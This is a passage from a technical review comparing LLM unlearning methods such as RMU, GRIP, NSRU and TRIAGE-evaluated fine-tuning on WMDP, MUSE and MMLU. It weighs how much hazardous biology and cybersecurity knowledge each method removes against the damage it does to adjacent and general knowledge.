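The most important omission is RMU, which Batorski and colleagues tested on TOFU-10% but not on WMDP, the benchmark it was designed for. RMU removed most of Zephyr's hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge and lowered its MMLU score by only one point. Zephyr is a weaker model than Llama-3, so this result doesn't show that RMU would beat GROM on Llama-3. But the table compares GROM only with methods that had already done worse than RMU.

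Wang and colleagues ran both RMU and UUE on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but their biology and cybersecurity columns for this model appear to be swapped. They report that the original model scored 47.2% in biology and 70.8% in cybersecurity, whereas Batorski and colleagues found 73% in biology. If the columns are swapped, RMU lowered biology accuracy from 70.8% to 28.3%, and UUE lowered it to 22.9%. MMLU accuracy fell from 63.1% to 57.2% with RMU and to 59.0% with UUE.

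On that reading, RMU removed about as much biology knowledge as GROM but lost six points on MMLU, compared with GROM's ten. UUE removed more and lost only four. These figures are a poor basis for ranking the methods, because the two studies used different test procedures and there appears to be a labelling error. Still, they don't support the idea that GROM does less damage than RMU.

UUE's advantage over RMU is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues' scores for RMU on Yi-34B match those of Li and colleagues on cybersecurity and MMLU, but they list biology accuracy as 51.2%, while Li and colleagues reported 30.7%. UUE's biology accuracy, 45.2%, is lower than the 51.2% but well above the 30.7%. If Li and colleagues' figure is correct, RMU removed much more biology knowledge than UUE, with nearly the same MMLU score (70.6% against 71.0%).

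On Zephyr, UUE lowered biology accuracy from 64.5% to 37.0% and cybersecurity accuracy from 44.5% to 33.8%. MMLU fell from 60.8% to 48.7%, so UUE's hard constraint did not prevent a 12-point loss, even though removal was incomplete. RMU did worse in the same test, with 40.9% in biology and 42.4% on MMLU, but several other teams have found RMU near 30% in biology and 57% on MMLU. Wang and colleagues say that their MMLU test focused on subjects close to biosecurity and cybersecurity. RMU does most of its damage in those subjects, which could explain some of its lower MMLU score here but not the weaker removal.

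### Related knowledge in news and books

Batorski and colleagues give no separate WMDP results for virology or college biology, and none for the fluency of the edited model's writing. A ten-point drop in average MMLU could come from moderate damage in every subject or severe damage in a few dozen. Virology and college biology make up about 2% of the questions, so even a total loss in both would explain very little of the drop. GROM must have damaged subjects well outside biology, unlike RMU on Zephyr.

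Their closest evidence on related knowledge comes from MUSE, a benchmark with two parts. In one, a model has to forget the Harry Potter novels but retain information from a fan encyclopedia about them. In the other, it has to forget some BBC news articles but retain others. The table shows how well the models answered questions about each set, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Method | Books, forget | Books, retain | News, forget | News, retain |
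|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.3 | 67.0 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| Trained without the forget set | 28.9 | 74.5 | 33.3 | 53.8 |
| GROM | 36.9 | 65.6 | 24.0 | 26.4 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 23.7 | 56.9 | 37.6 |
| SimNPO | 0.0 | 48.3 | 44.8 | 39.7 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 0.1 | 31.3 | 28.2 |

In the test on the novels, GROM preserved nearly all the related knowledge, while NPO erased about two-thirds of it. GROM also removed less of the target knowledge, but the fine-tuning methods removed much more than they needed to, since even a model that had never seen the novels could answer some of the questions.

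On the news articles, GROM lost more than half of the related knowledge and did about as well as gradient difference. NPO and SimNPO kept more of that knowledge but removed less. GROM's retain weight was 10 for the news and 80 for the books, so a higher weight on the news might have kept more of the related knowledge but weakened removal.

On MUSE, GROM's retain set came from the same field as the forget set, and its target largely spared words that were also common in the retain texts. GROM had neither protection on WMDP, where the retain keys came from general encyclopedia text and the target pushed every forget token equally hard. When Batorski and colleagues stopped sparing the shared words on the MUSE news articles, the combined score fell from 55.5 to 42.1. The good result on the MUSE books may therefore not carry over to harmless virology.

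## GRIP and null-space LoRA: editing constraints inside fine-tuning

AlphaEdit and UUE combine a null-space constraint with a closed-form solution. Several fine-tuning methods from 2025 and 2026 apply the same constraint at every gradient step instead. Experiments with these methods help show how much of the protection comes from the constraint and how much from other parts of the method.

### Projecting the gradient

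For one token, the gradient of a loss with respect to a matrix *W* is δ*x*ᵀ, where *x* is the key and δ is the gradient with respect to the matrix's output. Let *P* again be AlphaEdit's projector. Multiplying the gradient by *P* gives

δ*x*ᵀ*P* = δ(*Px*)ᵀ

If *Pk* = 0 for a retained key *k*, this step leaves the output for *k* unchanged, because the change is a multiple of δ*x*ᵀ*Pk*, which is zero. The same is true of every later step, so the sum of the updates also leaves that output unchanged.

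In the earlier toy example, *W* was (2, 3), the retained key (1, 0) and the forget key (0.6, 0.8). The projector sets the first entry of each step to zero. With the same step size as before, the forget output falls from 3.6 to 1.7 after 11 steps and below 0.01 after 100. The retained output stays at 2, whereas unconstrained training lowered it to 1.1 by step 11. The final matrix is the same one that weight editing produced, so the output for the unlisted harmless text falls just as much.

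The guarantee is weaker in a real network. Changes in early layers alter the keys that reach later ones, so a projector computed before training goes out of date. Optimisers such as Adam also rescale each entry of the gradient, which can give a projected step a component along the retained keys again.

Another approach projects the forget gradient away from the gradient of the retain loss, instead of away from the retained keys. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) derives the effect of one such step. If η is the step size, *g* the projected gradient and *H* the matrix of second derivatives of the retain loss, that loss changes by approximately

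½η² *g*ᵀ*Hg*

The larger term, proportional to η, disappears, leaving damage proportional to η². Halving the step size cuts this damage to a quarter per step, but training then needs about twice as many steps, so the total only halves. The constraint also protects only the average retain loss, so one retained text can get worse if another improves, whereas a constraint on the keys protects each text separately.

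Both approaches come from continual learning, where a model learns a series of tasks without losing the earlier ones. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) reports that researchers then applied them to unlearning, first in image classifiers. *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) says the main obstacle in language models is the amount of computation required, because several of these methods must factorise large matrices of activations, often for every layer. The paper's own method, GU, uses the retain gradient and accounts for the optimiser's rescaling.

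### Confining a low-rank adapter

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a lightweight form of fine-tuning that freezes *W* and trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, whose product is the weight change. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 64 has about 3% as many parameters as the matrix. Even a small adapter can damage retained knowledge, because the weight change can point in directions the model uses to process retained texts.

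Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, place a projector in front of the adapter. Their method is called NSRU. For an input *h*, the layer's output becomes

*Wh* + (α/*r*) *BAPh*

where *r* is the rank and α a scaling constant. If *h* lies entirely in the protected directions, *Ph* = 0 and the adapter has no effect, whatever values *A* and *B* take. The optimiser's rescaling can't undo this, because the projector is part of the layer's computation and not a correction to the gradient.

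A developer could instead train an ordinary adapter and project it afterwards. *Orthogonal Subspace Projection for Continual Machine Unlearning via SVD-Based LoRA* (2026) warns that this can weaken the removal considerably, because the projection moves the weights away from the solution found in training. *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses a softer constraint, a penalty that pushes the adapter's output to be orthogonal to the main directions of the retained outputs. The penalty limits how the outputs for retained texts can change but doesn't prevent them from changing.

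### GRIP and the router

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. *GRIP* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers with 128 experts each. The router scores the experts by multiplying the token's vector by a matrix Θ with one row per expert, and the eight experts with the highest scores process the token.

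Fine-tuning can lower the forget loss by sending hazardous text to the wrong experts, which leaves the knowledge in place. Harmless text passes through the same router, so its path changes too. Zhu and colleagues measure this change with routing stability, the number of experts selected both before and after unlearning divided by the number selected at either time. After RMU, routing stability on retained texts was 0.43, so roughly three of the eight selected experts had changed.

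GRIP constrains only the router, not the experts' weights. If the original router selected an expert for a retained token, that expert's score must stay the same. The other experts' scores can change as long as they stay below the lowest selected score. For example, if three experts have scores of 5, 4 and 3 and the router picks the top two, the third score must stay below 4.

There are two versions of GRIP. The first projects each router update during training, using the current batch of retained texts, and takes 1.71 times as long as ordinary training. The second trains without any constraint and then repairs the router with a closed-form edit. Let *X* hold the retained representations before unlearning, and let *X*′ and Θ′ be the representations and the router afterwards. The correction Δ is the least-squares solution of

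(Θ′ + Δ)*X*′ = Θ*X*

This version takes 1.21 times as long as ordinary training.

The table shows accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, then on MMLU, where the original model scores about 70%. SEUF is an earlier method that penalises changes to the router and trains only the most relevant expert.

| Forgetting method | No constraint (%) | SEUF (%) | GRIP, during training (%) | GRIP, after training (%) |
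|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 26 / 32 | 27 / 44 | 24 / 51 | 26 / 55 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 28 / 35 | 25 / 49 | 27 / 58 | 26 / 59 |
| NPO | 33 / 48 | 34 / 53 | 29 / 62 | 25 / 59 |
| RMU | 26 / 35 | 25 / 58 | 24 / 65 | 28 / 66 |

GRIP raised MMLU by 11 to 31 points, while its two versions differed by at most four points. Preserving the routing therefore mattered far more here than whether gradient steps or a formula did it. Results were similar on a smaller model, Qwen1.5-MoE, where RMU left MMLU at 38% without a constraint and at 61% or 63% with GRIP.

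In a separate MMLU test with no worked examples in the prompt, models with GRIP kept 86% to 90% of the original score, while unconstrained models kept about 66%. Zhu and colleagues warn against comparing these percentages with the scores in the table because the test formats differ.

GRIP's advantage does not come from forgetting less. Zhu and colleagues trained each model until its cybersecurity score matched the unconstrained baseline as closely as possible. For every method except NPO, all scores ended within three points of chance. With NPO, the unconstrained model stalled at 33% while the GRIP models forgot more, which put GRIP at a disadvantage in the comparison. The unconstrained models had also forgotten less than their scores suggest. When Zhu and colleagues forced the hazardous questions through the original experts, accuracy rose from 26% to 37% without a constraint, but only from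 24% to 27% with GRIP.

The claim that GRIP brings mixture-of-experts models close to the results of unlearning in dense models is less reliable. The comparison row lists an MMLU score of 70% for Zephyr-7B, but Li and colleagues measured 58.1% for that model even before unlearning.

GRIP also can't make up for a forgetting loss that damages the experts themselves. On the MUSE news articles, it raised the score for retained knowledge from 14.2 to about 40 with RMU, but only from 4.3 to at most 11.4 with gradient difference.

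### Ablations of GRIP

Zhu and colleagues varied the treatment of the router while keeping RMU as the forgetting method:

| Treatment of the router | Cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) | Routing stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 26 | 35 | 0.43 |
| Frozen weights | 26 | 32 | 0.57 |
| Constraint on forget texts only | 26 | 41 | 0.51 |
| Soft penalty, all experts trained | 26 | 47 | 0.88 |
| All scores fixed on retained texts | 38 | 68 | 0.96 |
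| GRIP, during training | 24 | 65 | 0.96 |

A soft penalty accounts for 12 of the 30 points that separate GRIP from unconstrained training, and the hard constraint adds the other 18. The hard constraint helped much less when training changed only one expert: MMLU was 60%, compared with 58% for the soft penalty. Fixing every score on retained texts gave the highest MMLU but left cybersecurity accuracy at 38%, so part of that protection came from weaker removal.

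The frozen router's result is harder to explain, because a router that never changes satisfies GRIP's training constraint perfectly, yet MMLU fell to 32%. Zhu and colleagues point out that changes in the experts alter the representations reaching later routers, so those routers select different experts even if their weights stay the same. The closed-form version corrects this by refitting the router to the new representations, but the training version's constraint only stops the router from adding to the change in selections. The training version must therefore benefit from something besides the constraint. The router might reduce the pressure on the experts by rerouting hazardous text, but the forced-expert test suggests that it does little of this.

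### Null-space LoRA on WMDP

Ju and colleagues tested NSRU on Zephyr-7B. They attached rank-64 adapters to the attention matrices in the last 16 layers and trained for 300 steps. To find the protected directions, they took the last token's vector from each retained text and kept enough directions to account for 90% of the vectors' total squared length, up to 128. The projector therefore protects at most about 3% of the space's 4,096 dimensions.

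The training loss combines a term that trains the model to give a safe reply written by another language model, gradient ascent on the original answer, and an ordinary retain loss. The adjacent score is the model's average score on benign MMLU subjects close to the target.

| Method | Biology (%) | MMLU (%) | Adjacent (%) | Cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) | Adjacent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
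| Original | 63.6 | 57.7 | 64.9 | 44.7 | 57.7 | 55.3 |
| Gradient difference | 24.0 | 26.9 | 26.2 | 24.6 | 25.5 | 29.7 |
| NPO | 24.7 | 23.3 | 23.6 | 24.9 | 25.8 | 24.3 |
| RMU | 24.7 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 26.6 | 23.0 | 26.3 |
| NSRU | 27.3 | 56.5 | 63.9 | 27.7 | 57.5 | 52.3 |

NSRU had a removal strength of 94% in biology and 86% in cybersecurity, and it lowered MMLU by about one point or less. These are among the best results for Zephyr, but the baselines exaggerate its advantage. RMU reduced MMLU to chance in this comparison, while Li and colleagues and several later teams kept MMLU near 57% with RMU. Compared with those results, NSRU removes somewhat more biology knowledge and lowers general ability by about the same amount.

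Scores on the adjacent subjects fell by only one point in biology and three in cybersecurity. The cybersecurity result is promising because RMU lowered Zephyr's computer security score by 20 points. The biology result is less informative. Ju and colleagues give college biology and genetics as examples of the adjacent subjects, and RMU had also largely preserved the college biology score while sharply lowering the virology score.

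### Collapse of Irrelevant Representations

In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) use a projection that doesn't depend on retained texts. They assume that what the forget texts have in common is general knowledge and that only the rest is specific to the hazardous facts.

In their example, a small Llama model has to forget that Paris is the capital of France. The similarity of the weight updates suggests that it also forgets that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly. The two sentences produce nearly the same activations, so an update built from those activations can't target one fact without affecting the other.

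CIR computes the principal components, or main directions of variation, of the activations and gradients at each MLP block. It removes the mean from both, along with 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients. It then multiplies the remaining activations and gradients to get the weight update, and recomputes the components after each pass through the data. CIR can compute the components from other texts, but using the forget set worked best.

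Sondej and Yang measured general disruption by the rise in the model's loss on WikiText, and stopped CIR once this loss had risen by 0.1%. At that limit, gradient difference and Circuit Breakers (which pushes activations on forget texts away from their original values) had lowered WMDP accuracy by at most one point, so Sondej and Yang allowed them a 3% rise. For a model with a loss of 2, these limits correspond to perplexity increases of about 0.2% and 6%. The reported thirtyfold difference in disruption therefore reflects the stopping rules they chose. But with the same forgetting loss and the same limit, adding the projection left less hazardous knowledge in the model, even after an attempt to retrain it.

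WikiText loss doesn't measure whether the model still knows introductory virology. The task was also narrower than removing a whole field, because the forget set consisted of simple sentences restating the answers to 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions. The usual WMDP forget sets leave out the test questions.

### The retain loss and the retained data

Ju and colleagues tested the individual parts of NSRU only on TOFU. Lower extraction strength means more forgetting, and retained overlap measures how closely the model's answers to retained questions match the correct answers.

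| Version | Extraction strength | Retained overlap | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Full NSRU | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Without the projector | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Without the retain loss | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

At equal extraction strength, the projector added 0.06 to retained overlap and 0.07 to utility. Without the retain loss, utility fell to zero even with the projector in place. Most of the protection in this test therefore came from the retain loss, an ordinary part of fine-tuning.

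The projector matters more when nothing else protects the retained texts. *Nullify* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a closed-form correction to the activations while the model runs, without a retain loss. Removing the projector lowered utility on TOFU from 0.62 to 0.36, even at the most favourable strength.

The choice of retained data can matter about as much as the projector did in NSRU. *GRACE* (2026) describes how to select small forget and retain sets. With SimNPO on Llama-3.1-8B, replacing only the retain set with one chosen by another method lowered utility from 0.57 to 0.51 on WMDP biology and barely changed the forgetting score.

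Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, argues that computing the protected directions from generic retained text leaves adjacent knowledge unprotected. Ronchetti instead computed them from benign questions matched to hazardous ones, and applied the constraint to both a LoRA adapter and a closed-form edit. Accuracy on the matched benign questions stayed at 99.6% or higher with both methods.

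Removal varied widely, however. With the adapter, Qwen3.5-4B answered 3.9% of hazardous requests, down from 22.5%, but Gemma-3-4B still answered 23.3%, down from 30.6%. On the cybersecurity questions, the closed-form edit had a removal strength of 51% for Granite-4.2-3B and 12% for Gemma. The two versions were tested differently, so these figures don't show which is better, but weak removal probably explains some of the high benign scores.

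A shortage of free directions is an unlikely cause, because the benign questions took up only 8% of the dimensions on average. Wang and colleagues point out that the edit can act only on the part of the hazardous text's representation that lies outside the protected directions, so the size of that part is what matters. Adding benign virology to the retained data would protect that knowledge better but leave less of the hazardous representation open to editing. For this reason, *KUDA* (2026) relaxes the projector to also allow changes in directions that retained texts use only weakly.

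## TRIAGE: damage to adjacent knowledge across twelve fine-tuning methods

Most WMDP comparisons so far either averaged the adjacent subjects together or did not test them. In September 2026, Ataee and Triantafillou tested twelve fine-tuning methods on these subjects under one protocol, TRIAGE. They measured accuracy on harmless questions near the target and how much each method changed the model internally. The methods that removed most of the hazardous knowledge also damaged adjacent knowledge, but by very different amounts.

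### Forget, adjacent and generic data

TRIAGE divides the data into forget, adjacent and generic groups, with the generic group drawn from outside the target field. Many evaluations compare only the forget and generic groups, so they would miss the damage if a method ruined harmless biology knowledge and left everything else intact. *PreUnlearn* uses a similar division. Across two model families and three unlearning methods, it found that damage shrank with distance from the target but remained visible outside it.

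For the accuracy tests on WMDP, the forget group is the hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions, the adjacent group is the MMLU subjects virology, college biology and computer security, and the generic group is the rest of MMLU. The internal measures use running text instead, with the WMDP forget texts as the forget group, general texts on bioscience and programming as the adjacent group, and WikiText as the generic group.

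The four models are Llama-3.2-3B, Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B. Seven of the methods are familiar: gradient ascent, gradient difference, direct preference optimization (DPO), NPO, SimNPO, RMU and Adaptive RMU. Of the other five, RSV steers activations much as RMU does, ATU works on text embeddings, and Obliviate adds distillation to an ordinary retain loss. LoKU+FILA chooses an adapter's starting weights by their importance, and SPUL learns a prompt of 20 artificial tokens. All twelve methods train LoRA adapters on the attention and MLP matrices of every layer, although SPUL merges its adapter into the model before learning the prompt.

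### What makes an adjacent set valid

Ataee and Triantafillou give three criteria for choosing adjacent data. The most important is that no item may require knowledge the developer wants to remove, because a lower score on such an item would be the intended result. Only human judgement can determine whether an item meets this criterion. Virology is difficult because a question about how a virus enters cells could be both textbook material and a step toward something dangerous.

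The original model must also score well above chance on the adjacent questions, because otherwise its score has little room to drop. Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.5% on the biology part and 75.0% on the security part. Zephyr scored 52.5% and 65.0%, which left less room for a drop.

The last criterion is whether the model processes the forget and adjacent groups with overlapping weights. For each group, Ataee and Triantafillou listed the weights that most affect the model's predictions. On WMDP, the forget list shared more weights with the adjacent list than with the generic list, by 1 to 17 percentage points depending on the model and the length of the list. They treat this overlap as supporting evidence rather than a requirement, because texts can be related in meaning even if the model processes them with different weights.

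### Accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B

The behavioural measure is the relative accuracy drop:

δ = 100 × (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

Each drop is the relative fall in a group's average accuracy across biology and cybersecurity. RMU, for example, lowered the average on the hazardous questions from 57.0% to 29.4%, a drop of 48.4%. The ratio in the table is the adjacent drop divided by the forget drop, so a lower ratio means a more selective method.

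| Method | Forget drop (%) | Adjacent drop (%) | Ratio | Generic accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | – | 65.7 |
| ATU | 0.1 | 1.6 | – | 65.7 |
| Obliviate | 0.6 | 0.0 | – | 65.9 |
| RSV | −0.5 | 0.0 | – | 65.7 |
| RMU | 48.4 | 27.9 | 0.58 | 64.7 |
| Adaptive RMU | 53.9 | 49.2 | 0.91 | 61.4 |
| NPO | 29.4 | 16.4 | 0.56 | 62.9 |
| SimNPO | 32.0 | 22.9 | 0.72 | 60.8 |
| DPO | 9.3 | 6.6 | 0.71 | 64.1 |
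| LoKU+FILA | 58.9 | 59.0 | 1.00 | 25.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 55.1 | 57.4 | 1.04 | 26.8 |
| Gradient difference | 55.1 | 59.0 | 1.07 | 24.0 |
| SPUL | 55.1 | 59.0 | 1.07 | 23.9 |

ATU, Obliviate and RSV did no harm because they changed almost nothing. The last four methods reduced the model's accuracy to chance level on nearly everything. DPO did little damage, but it only lowered hazardous biology accuracy from 69.8% to 64.1%.

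RMU lowered generic accuracy by only one point but adjacent accuracy by 21, so the adjacent group is useful for finding damage that would be hard to see from generic accuracy alone. Adaptive RMU removed slightly more hazardous knowledge than RMU but did almost twice as much damage to adjacent knowledge.

The relative drop does not subtract the 25% that a model scores by guessing. A fall to chance would therefore be a 56% drop on the forget group but a 67% drop on the adjacent group, which started higher. If knowledge is measured as the score above chance, RMU removed 86% of the hazardous knowledge and 41% of the adjacent knowledge.

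### Small samples and full subject tests

The drops in adjacent knowledge above are based on very few questions. Ataee and Triantafillou used random subsets of 40 questions to save computing time. Every computer security score is a multiple of five points, so the computer security part probably had only 20 questions. A score near 75% on 20 questions has a margin of error of about 19 points either way.

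They also ran the full subject tests, with 100 to 166 questions each, on Llama-3.1-8B. They don't report the original model's scores on these tests, so the first row below averages the three methods that changed almost nothing. The last two columns show the adjacent drop and the ratio recalculated from the full tests, again with biology and security weighted equally.

| Method | Hazardous biology (%) | College biology (%) | Virology (%) | Hazardous cyber (%) | Computer security (%) | Adjacent drop (%) | Ratio |
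|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly unchanged models | 70 | 78 | 53 | 44 | 80 | – | – |
| RMU | 33 | 74 | 49 | 26 | 58 | 18 | 0.38 |
| Adaptive RMU | 27 | 71 | 31 | 26 | 32 | 44 | 0.81 |
| NPO | 53 | 76 | 54 | 28 | 58 | 16 | 0.54 |
| SimNPO | 50 | 76 | 51 | 27 | 48 | 24 | 0.74 |
| DPO | 64 | 75 | 53 | 39 | 70 | 8 | 0.88 |
| Gradient ascent | 25 | 28 | 28 | 27 | 28 | 61 | 1.11 |

RMU's drop in adjacent knowledge shrinks from 28% to 18%. RMU now looks more selective than NPO, though the two were nearly tied on the small subsets. The ranking of these methods therefore depends partly on which questions the evaluators sample.

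The damage also differs between fields. RMU cut hazardous biology accuracy to 33% and lowered virology accuracy by only four points, which is within the margin of error. It damaged virology much less than in the original RMU experiments, where virology accuracy fell almost to chance on Zephyr, but it also left somewhat more hazardous biology knowledge. Adaptive RMU lowered hazardous biology accuracy by another six points, and its virology score was 18 points below RMU's. The last part of the hazardous knowledge may be the hardest to separate from ordinary virology, although a comparison of two methods can't establish that.

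In cybersecurity, every method that brought the score on hazardous questions below 30% also lowered the score on harmless computer security questions by at least 22 points. RMU, which uses a loss on activations, and NPO, which uses a loss on output probabilities, lowered the computer security score by the same amount and removed similar amounts of hazardous knowledge.

### Shifts in parameter sensitivity

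Accuracy only shows how the model answers a certain kind of question. Ataee and Triantafillou therefore also measured how much each group's predictions depend on each weight, before and after unlearning. For weight *i* and a set of texts *C*, the sensitivity is

*F*ᵢ(*C*) = average over texts in *C* of (∂*L*/∂θᵢ)²

where *L* is the next-token loss and θᵢ is the weight. This is the diagonal of the empirical Fisher information, a standard way to estimate which weights matter for a task. If *F* is the list of all these values before unlearning and *F*′ the list afterwards, the shift is

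ΔCoFi = 100 × ‖*F* − *F*′‖ / ‖*F*‖

CoFi is short for Concept Fisher. Suppose a model has two weights with sensitivities of 4 and 3, and unlearning lowers the second sensitivity to 2.5. The change has length 0.5 and the original vector (4, 3) has length 5, so the shift is 10%. A large shift means the model now depends on its weights differently when it reads those texts, but the model may have only suppressed or rerouted the knowledge rather than lost it.

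The adjacency gap is the shift on the forget texts minus the shift on the adjacent texts. A positive gap means that the change is concentrated on the target. Ataee and Triantafillou use the shifts to sort each unlearned model into one of four classes, applying the rules in this order:

| Class | Rule |
|---|---|
| No-op | The shift is below 1.5% on every set of texts |
| Globally destructive | The generic shift is above 1% and at least 0.75 times the larger of the other two |
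| Partially localized | The adjacent shift is smaller than the forget shift |
| Collateral dominant | The adjacent shift is at least as large as the forget shift |

The cutoff of 0.75 was chosen after the results were known. On WMDP, no model had a ratio between 0.66 and 0.85, so any cutoff in that range puts the models in the same classes.

The next table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the three no-ops. The behavioural gap is the forget drop minus the adjacent drop, both measured on the small question subsets. The last column is the perplexity on adjacent text divided by its original value, rounded to a power of ten.

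| Method | Class | Forget shift (%) | Adjacent shift (%) | Generic shift (%) | Adjacency gap | Behavioural gap | Adjacent perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Partially localized | 7.05 | 6.04 | 0.24 | +1.01 | +20.5 | 10² |
| Adaptive RMU | Collateral dominant | 6.43 | 6.62 | 0.50 | −0.19 | +4.7 | 10⁵ |
| NPO | Collateral dominant | 6.06 | 12.24 | 1.85 | −6.18 | +13.0 | 10³⁰ |
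| SimNPO | Collateral dominant | 6.56 | 11.62 | 2.20 | −5.06 | +9.1 | 10²⁹ |
| DPO | Collateral dominant | 7.60 | 17.82 | 0.22 | −10.22 | +2.7 | 10²⁸ |
| LoKU+FILA | Globally destructive | 14.21 | 14.41 | 12.20 | −0.20 | −0.1 | 10⁴ |
| Gradient ascent | Globally destructive | 4.17 | 6.86 | 15.26 | −2.69 | −2.3 | 10⁷⁰ |
| Gradient difference | Globally destructive | 2.81 | 4.69 | 11.40 | −1.88 | −3.9 | 10⁷⁰ |
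| SPUL | Globally destructive | 5.24 | 5.54 | 21.87 | −0.30 | −3.9 | 10³³ |

RMU is the only method with a positive gap, but the gap is too small to trust because the 95% intervals for its forget and adjacent shifts overlap. The gap also comes entirely from cybersecurity. In biology, the forget shift is 5.98% and the adjacent shift is 6.03%, although Ataee and Triantafillou got 5.66% and 4.81% in a separate stability check on the biology texts, which would make the gap positive there too. This measure therefore doesn't reliably distinguish RMU from Adaptive RMU, even though their adjacent accuracies differ widely.

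### Why the two gaps disagree

Across the twelve methods, the adjacency gap and the behavioural gap are almost uncorrelated (*r* = −0.13). With so few methods, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.65 to 0.5. The two measures do agree about generic damage, since all four globally destructive methods also failed the generic MMLU questions.

The internal measure and the accuracy results disagree most for DPO, which shifted the adjacent texts more than twice as much as the forget texts but lowered adjacent accuracy by only 6.6%. Ataee and Triantafillou suggest that the internal measure may detect changes that never affect the model's answers, or that the multiple-choice questions may miss real damage. They recommend the adjacency gap as a way to pick out models that need further testing, and do not claim that it predicts lost accuracy. They also argue that it adds information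 because it doesn't duplicate the accuracy results, but a measure unrelated to damage wouldn't duplicate them either.

The measures also use different material. The internal gap comes from general bioscience and programming text, whereas the accuracy gap comes from exam questions that include virology. A method could therefore change how a model processes research papers without changing how it answers exam questions.

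The perplexity results suggest that this happened. After NPO, the model's perplexity on adjacent text was about 10³⁰ times higher, so it gave ordinary biology papers and program code almost no probability. Its college biology and virology scores hardly changed. NPO may have taught the model to avoid any text that looks like a technical document. Perplexity on WikiText rose by only about 10%, so a generic fluency check would have found almost nothing wrong.

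Another experiment suggests that much of the damage to adjacent knowledge is suppression. Ataee and Triantafillou fine-tuned the unlearned models on 50 documents from the forget set for five passes. The RMU model's hazardous biology accuracy rose from 32.9% to 69.4%, almost its original level. On the small subsets, its adjacent biology score rose from 60.0% to 77.5% and its computer security score from 50.0% to 75.0%, both the same as before unlearning. The fine-tuning used no adjacent texts, so RMU had probably blocked access to this knowledge without erasing it. The gradient ascent model stayed near chance.

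### The same method on other models

Each class applies to a method only on the model tested. Each cell below gives the forget drop, the adjacent drop and the class, in that order. The drops are percentages calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | RMU | Adaptive RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.0 / 18.2, partially localized | 49.5 / 54.5, collateral dominant | 33.4 / 16.4, collateral dominant |
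| Zephyr-7B | 51.5 / 36.2, collateral dominant | 2.4 / 6.4, partially localized | 23.5 / 4.3, collateral dominant |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.4 / 27.9, partially localized | 53.9 / 49.2, collateral dominant | 29.4 / 16.4, collateral dominant |
| Qwen3-32B | −1.6 / 1.5, no-op | 7.5 / 4.5, no-op | −1.8 / 1.5, collateral dominant |

RMU appears in three classes. On Zephyr, its forget and adjacent shifts were 22.10% and 22.55%, so close that a small change in either could have put it in a different class. On Qwen3-32B, RMU had no effect.

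Some of this variation probably comes from the settings. Ataee and Triantafillou used one set of hyperparameters per method, and for RMU they used the coefficient and retain weight that Li and colleagues had tuned for Zephyr. That coefficient may be too small for Qwen's activations, which would explain why RMU failed on Qwen. Adaptive RMU barely affected Zephyr here, though Dang and colleagues had used it to bring the same model close to chance on WMDP. These adapters also changed every layer, whereas the original RMU changed only three. The results fairly measure the twelve methods at these settings, but tuning could change their ranking.

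Ataee and Triantafillou reran eight of the methods with a little random noise added to the training, rather than with new random seeds. On WMDP, the class stayed the same in all 32 pairs of runs. The size of the shift was less stable. On Zephyr, DPO's shift on the adjacent biology texts was 12% in one run and 35% in the other.

The Qwen3-32B results are hard to interpret. Ten of the twelve unlearned models scored between 82.8% and 83.1% on hazardous biology, slightly above the original 81.5%, even though gradient ascent had multiplied one of these models' perplexity on the biology forget texts by about 10⁷⁰. The updates may have affected only running text, but scores this uniform could also come from a fault in the evaluation. The results are weak evidence that larger models resist side effects, especially since the hazardous knowledge remained too.

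### Harmless questions in a hazardous context

TRIAGE's adjacent questions cover subjects close to the target, whereas *RA²* puts ordinary questions in a hazardous context. In one test, a WMDP example comes before an MMLU question, and only the MMLU answer counts. RMU's accuracy fell from 56.4% to 29.4%, close to guessing.

Few users would put a real WMDP question before a harmless one, but milder wording can also disrupt a model's answers. After RMU, a model correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but it produced nonsense when the question followed a safety-review preface containing words such as "biosecurity". In a larger test with a short hazardous cue before each question, RMU scored 50.0%.

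RMU has this weakness because attention can carry the disrupted activations of hazardous words to the rest of the prompt. The paper's method, also called RA², changes the target for those activations. It stores activations from retained text and pulls each hazardous token's activation toward the nearest one, so the later layers receive input closer to normal. At similar forgetting, its general score was 56.6%, compared with 43.0% after a WMDP example and 56.2% after the short cue. Much of the damage in these tests therefore came from the choice of activation target, and another fine-tuning loss could avoid it.

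### What a test of a weight editor would need

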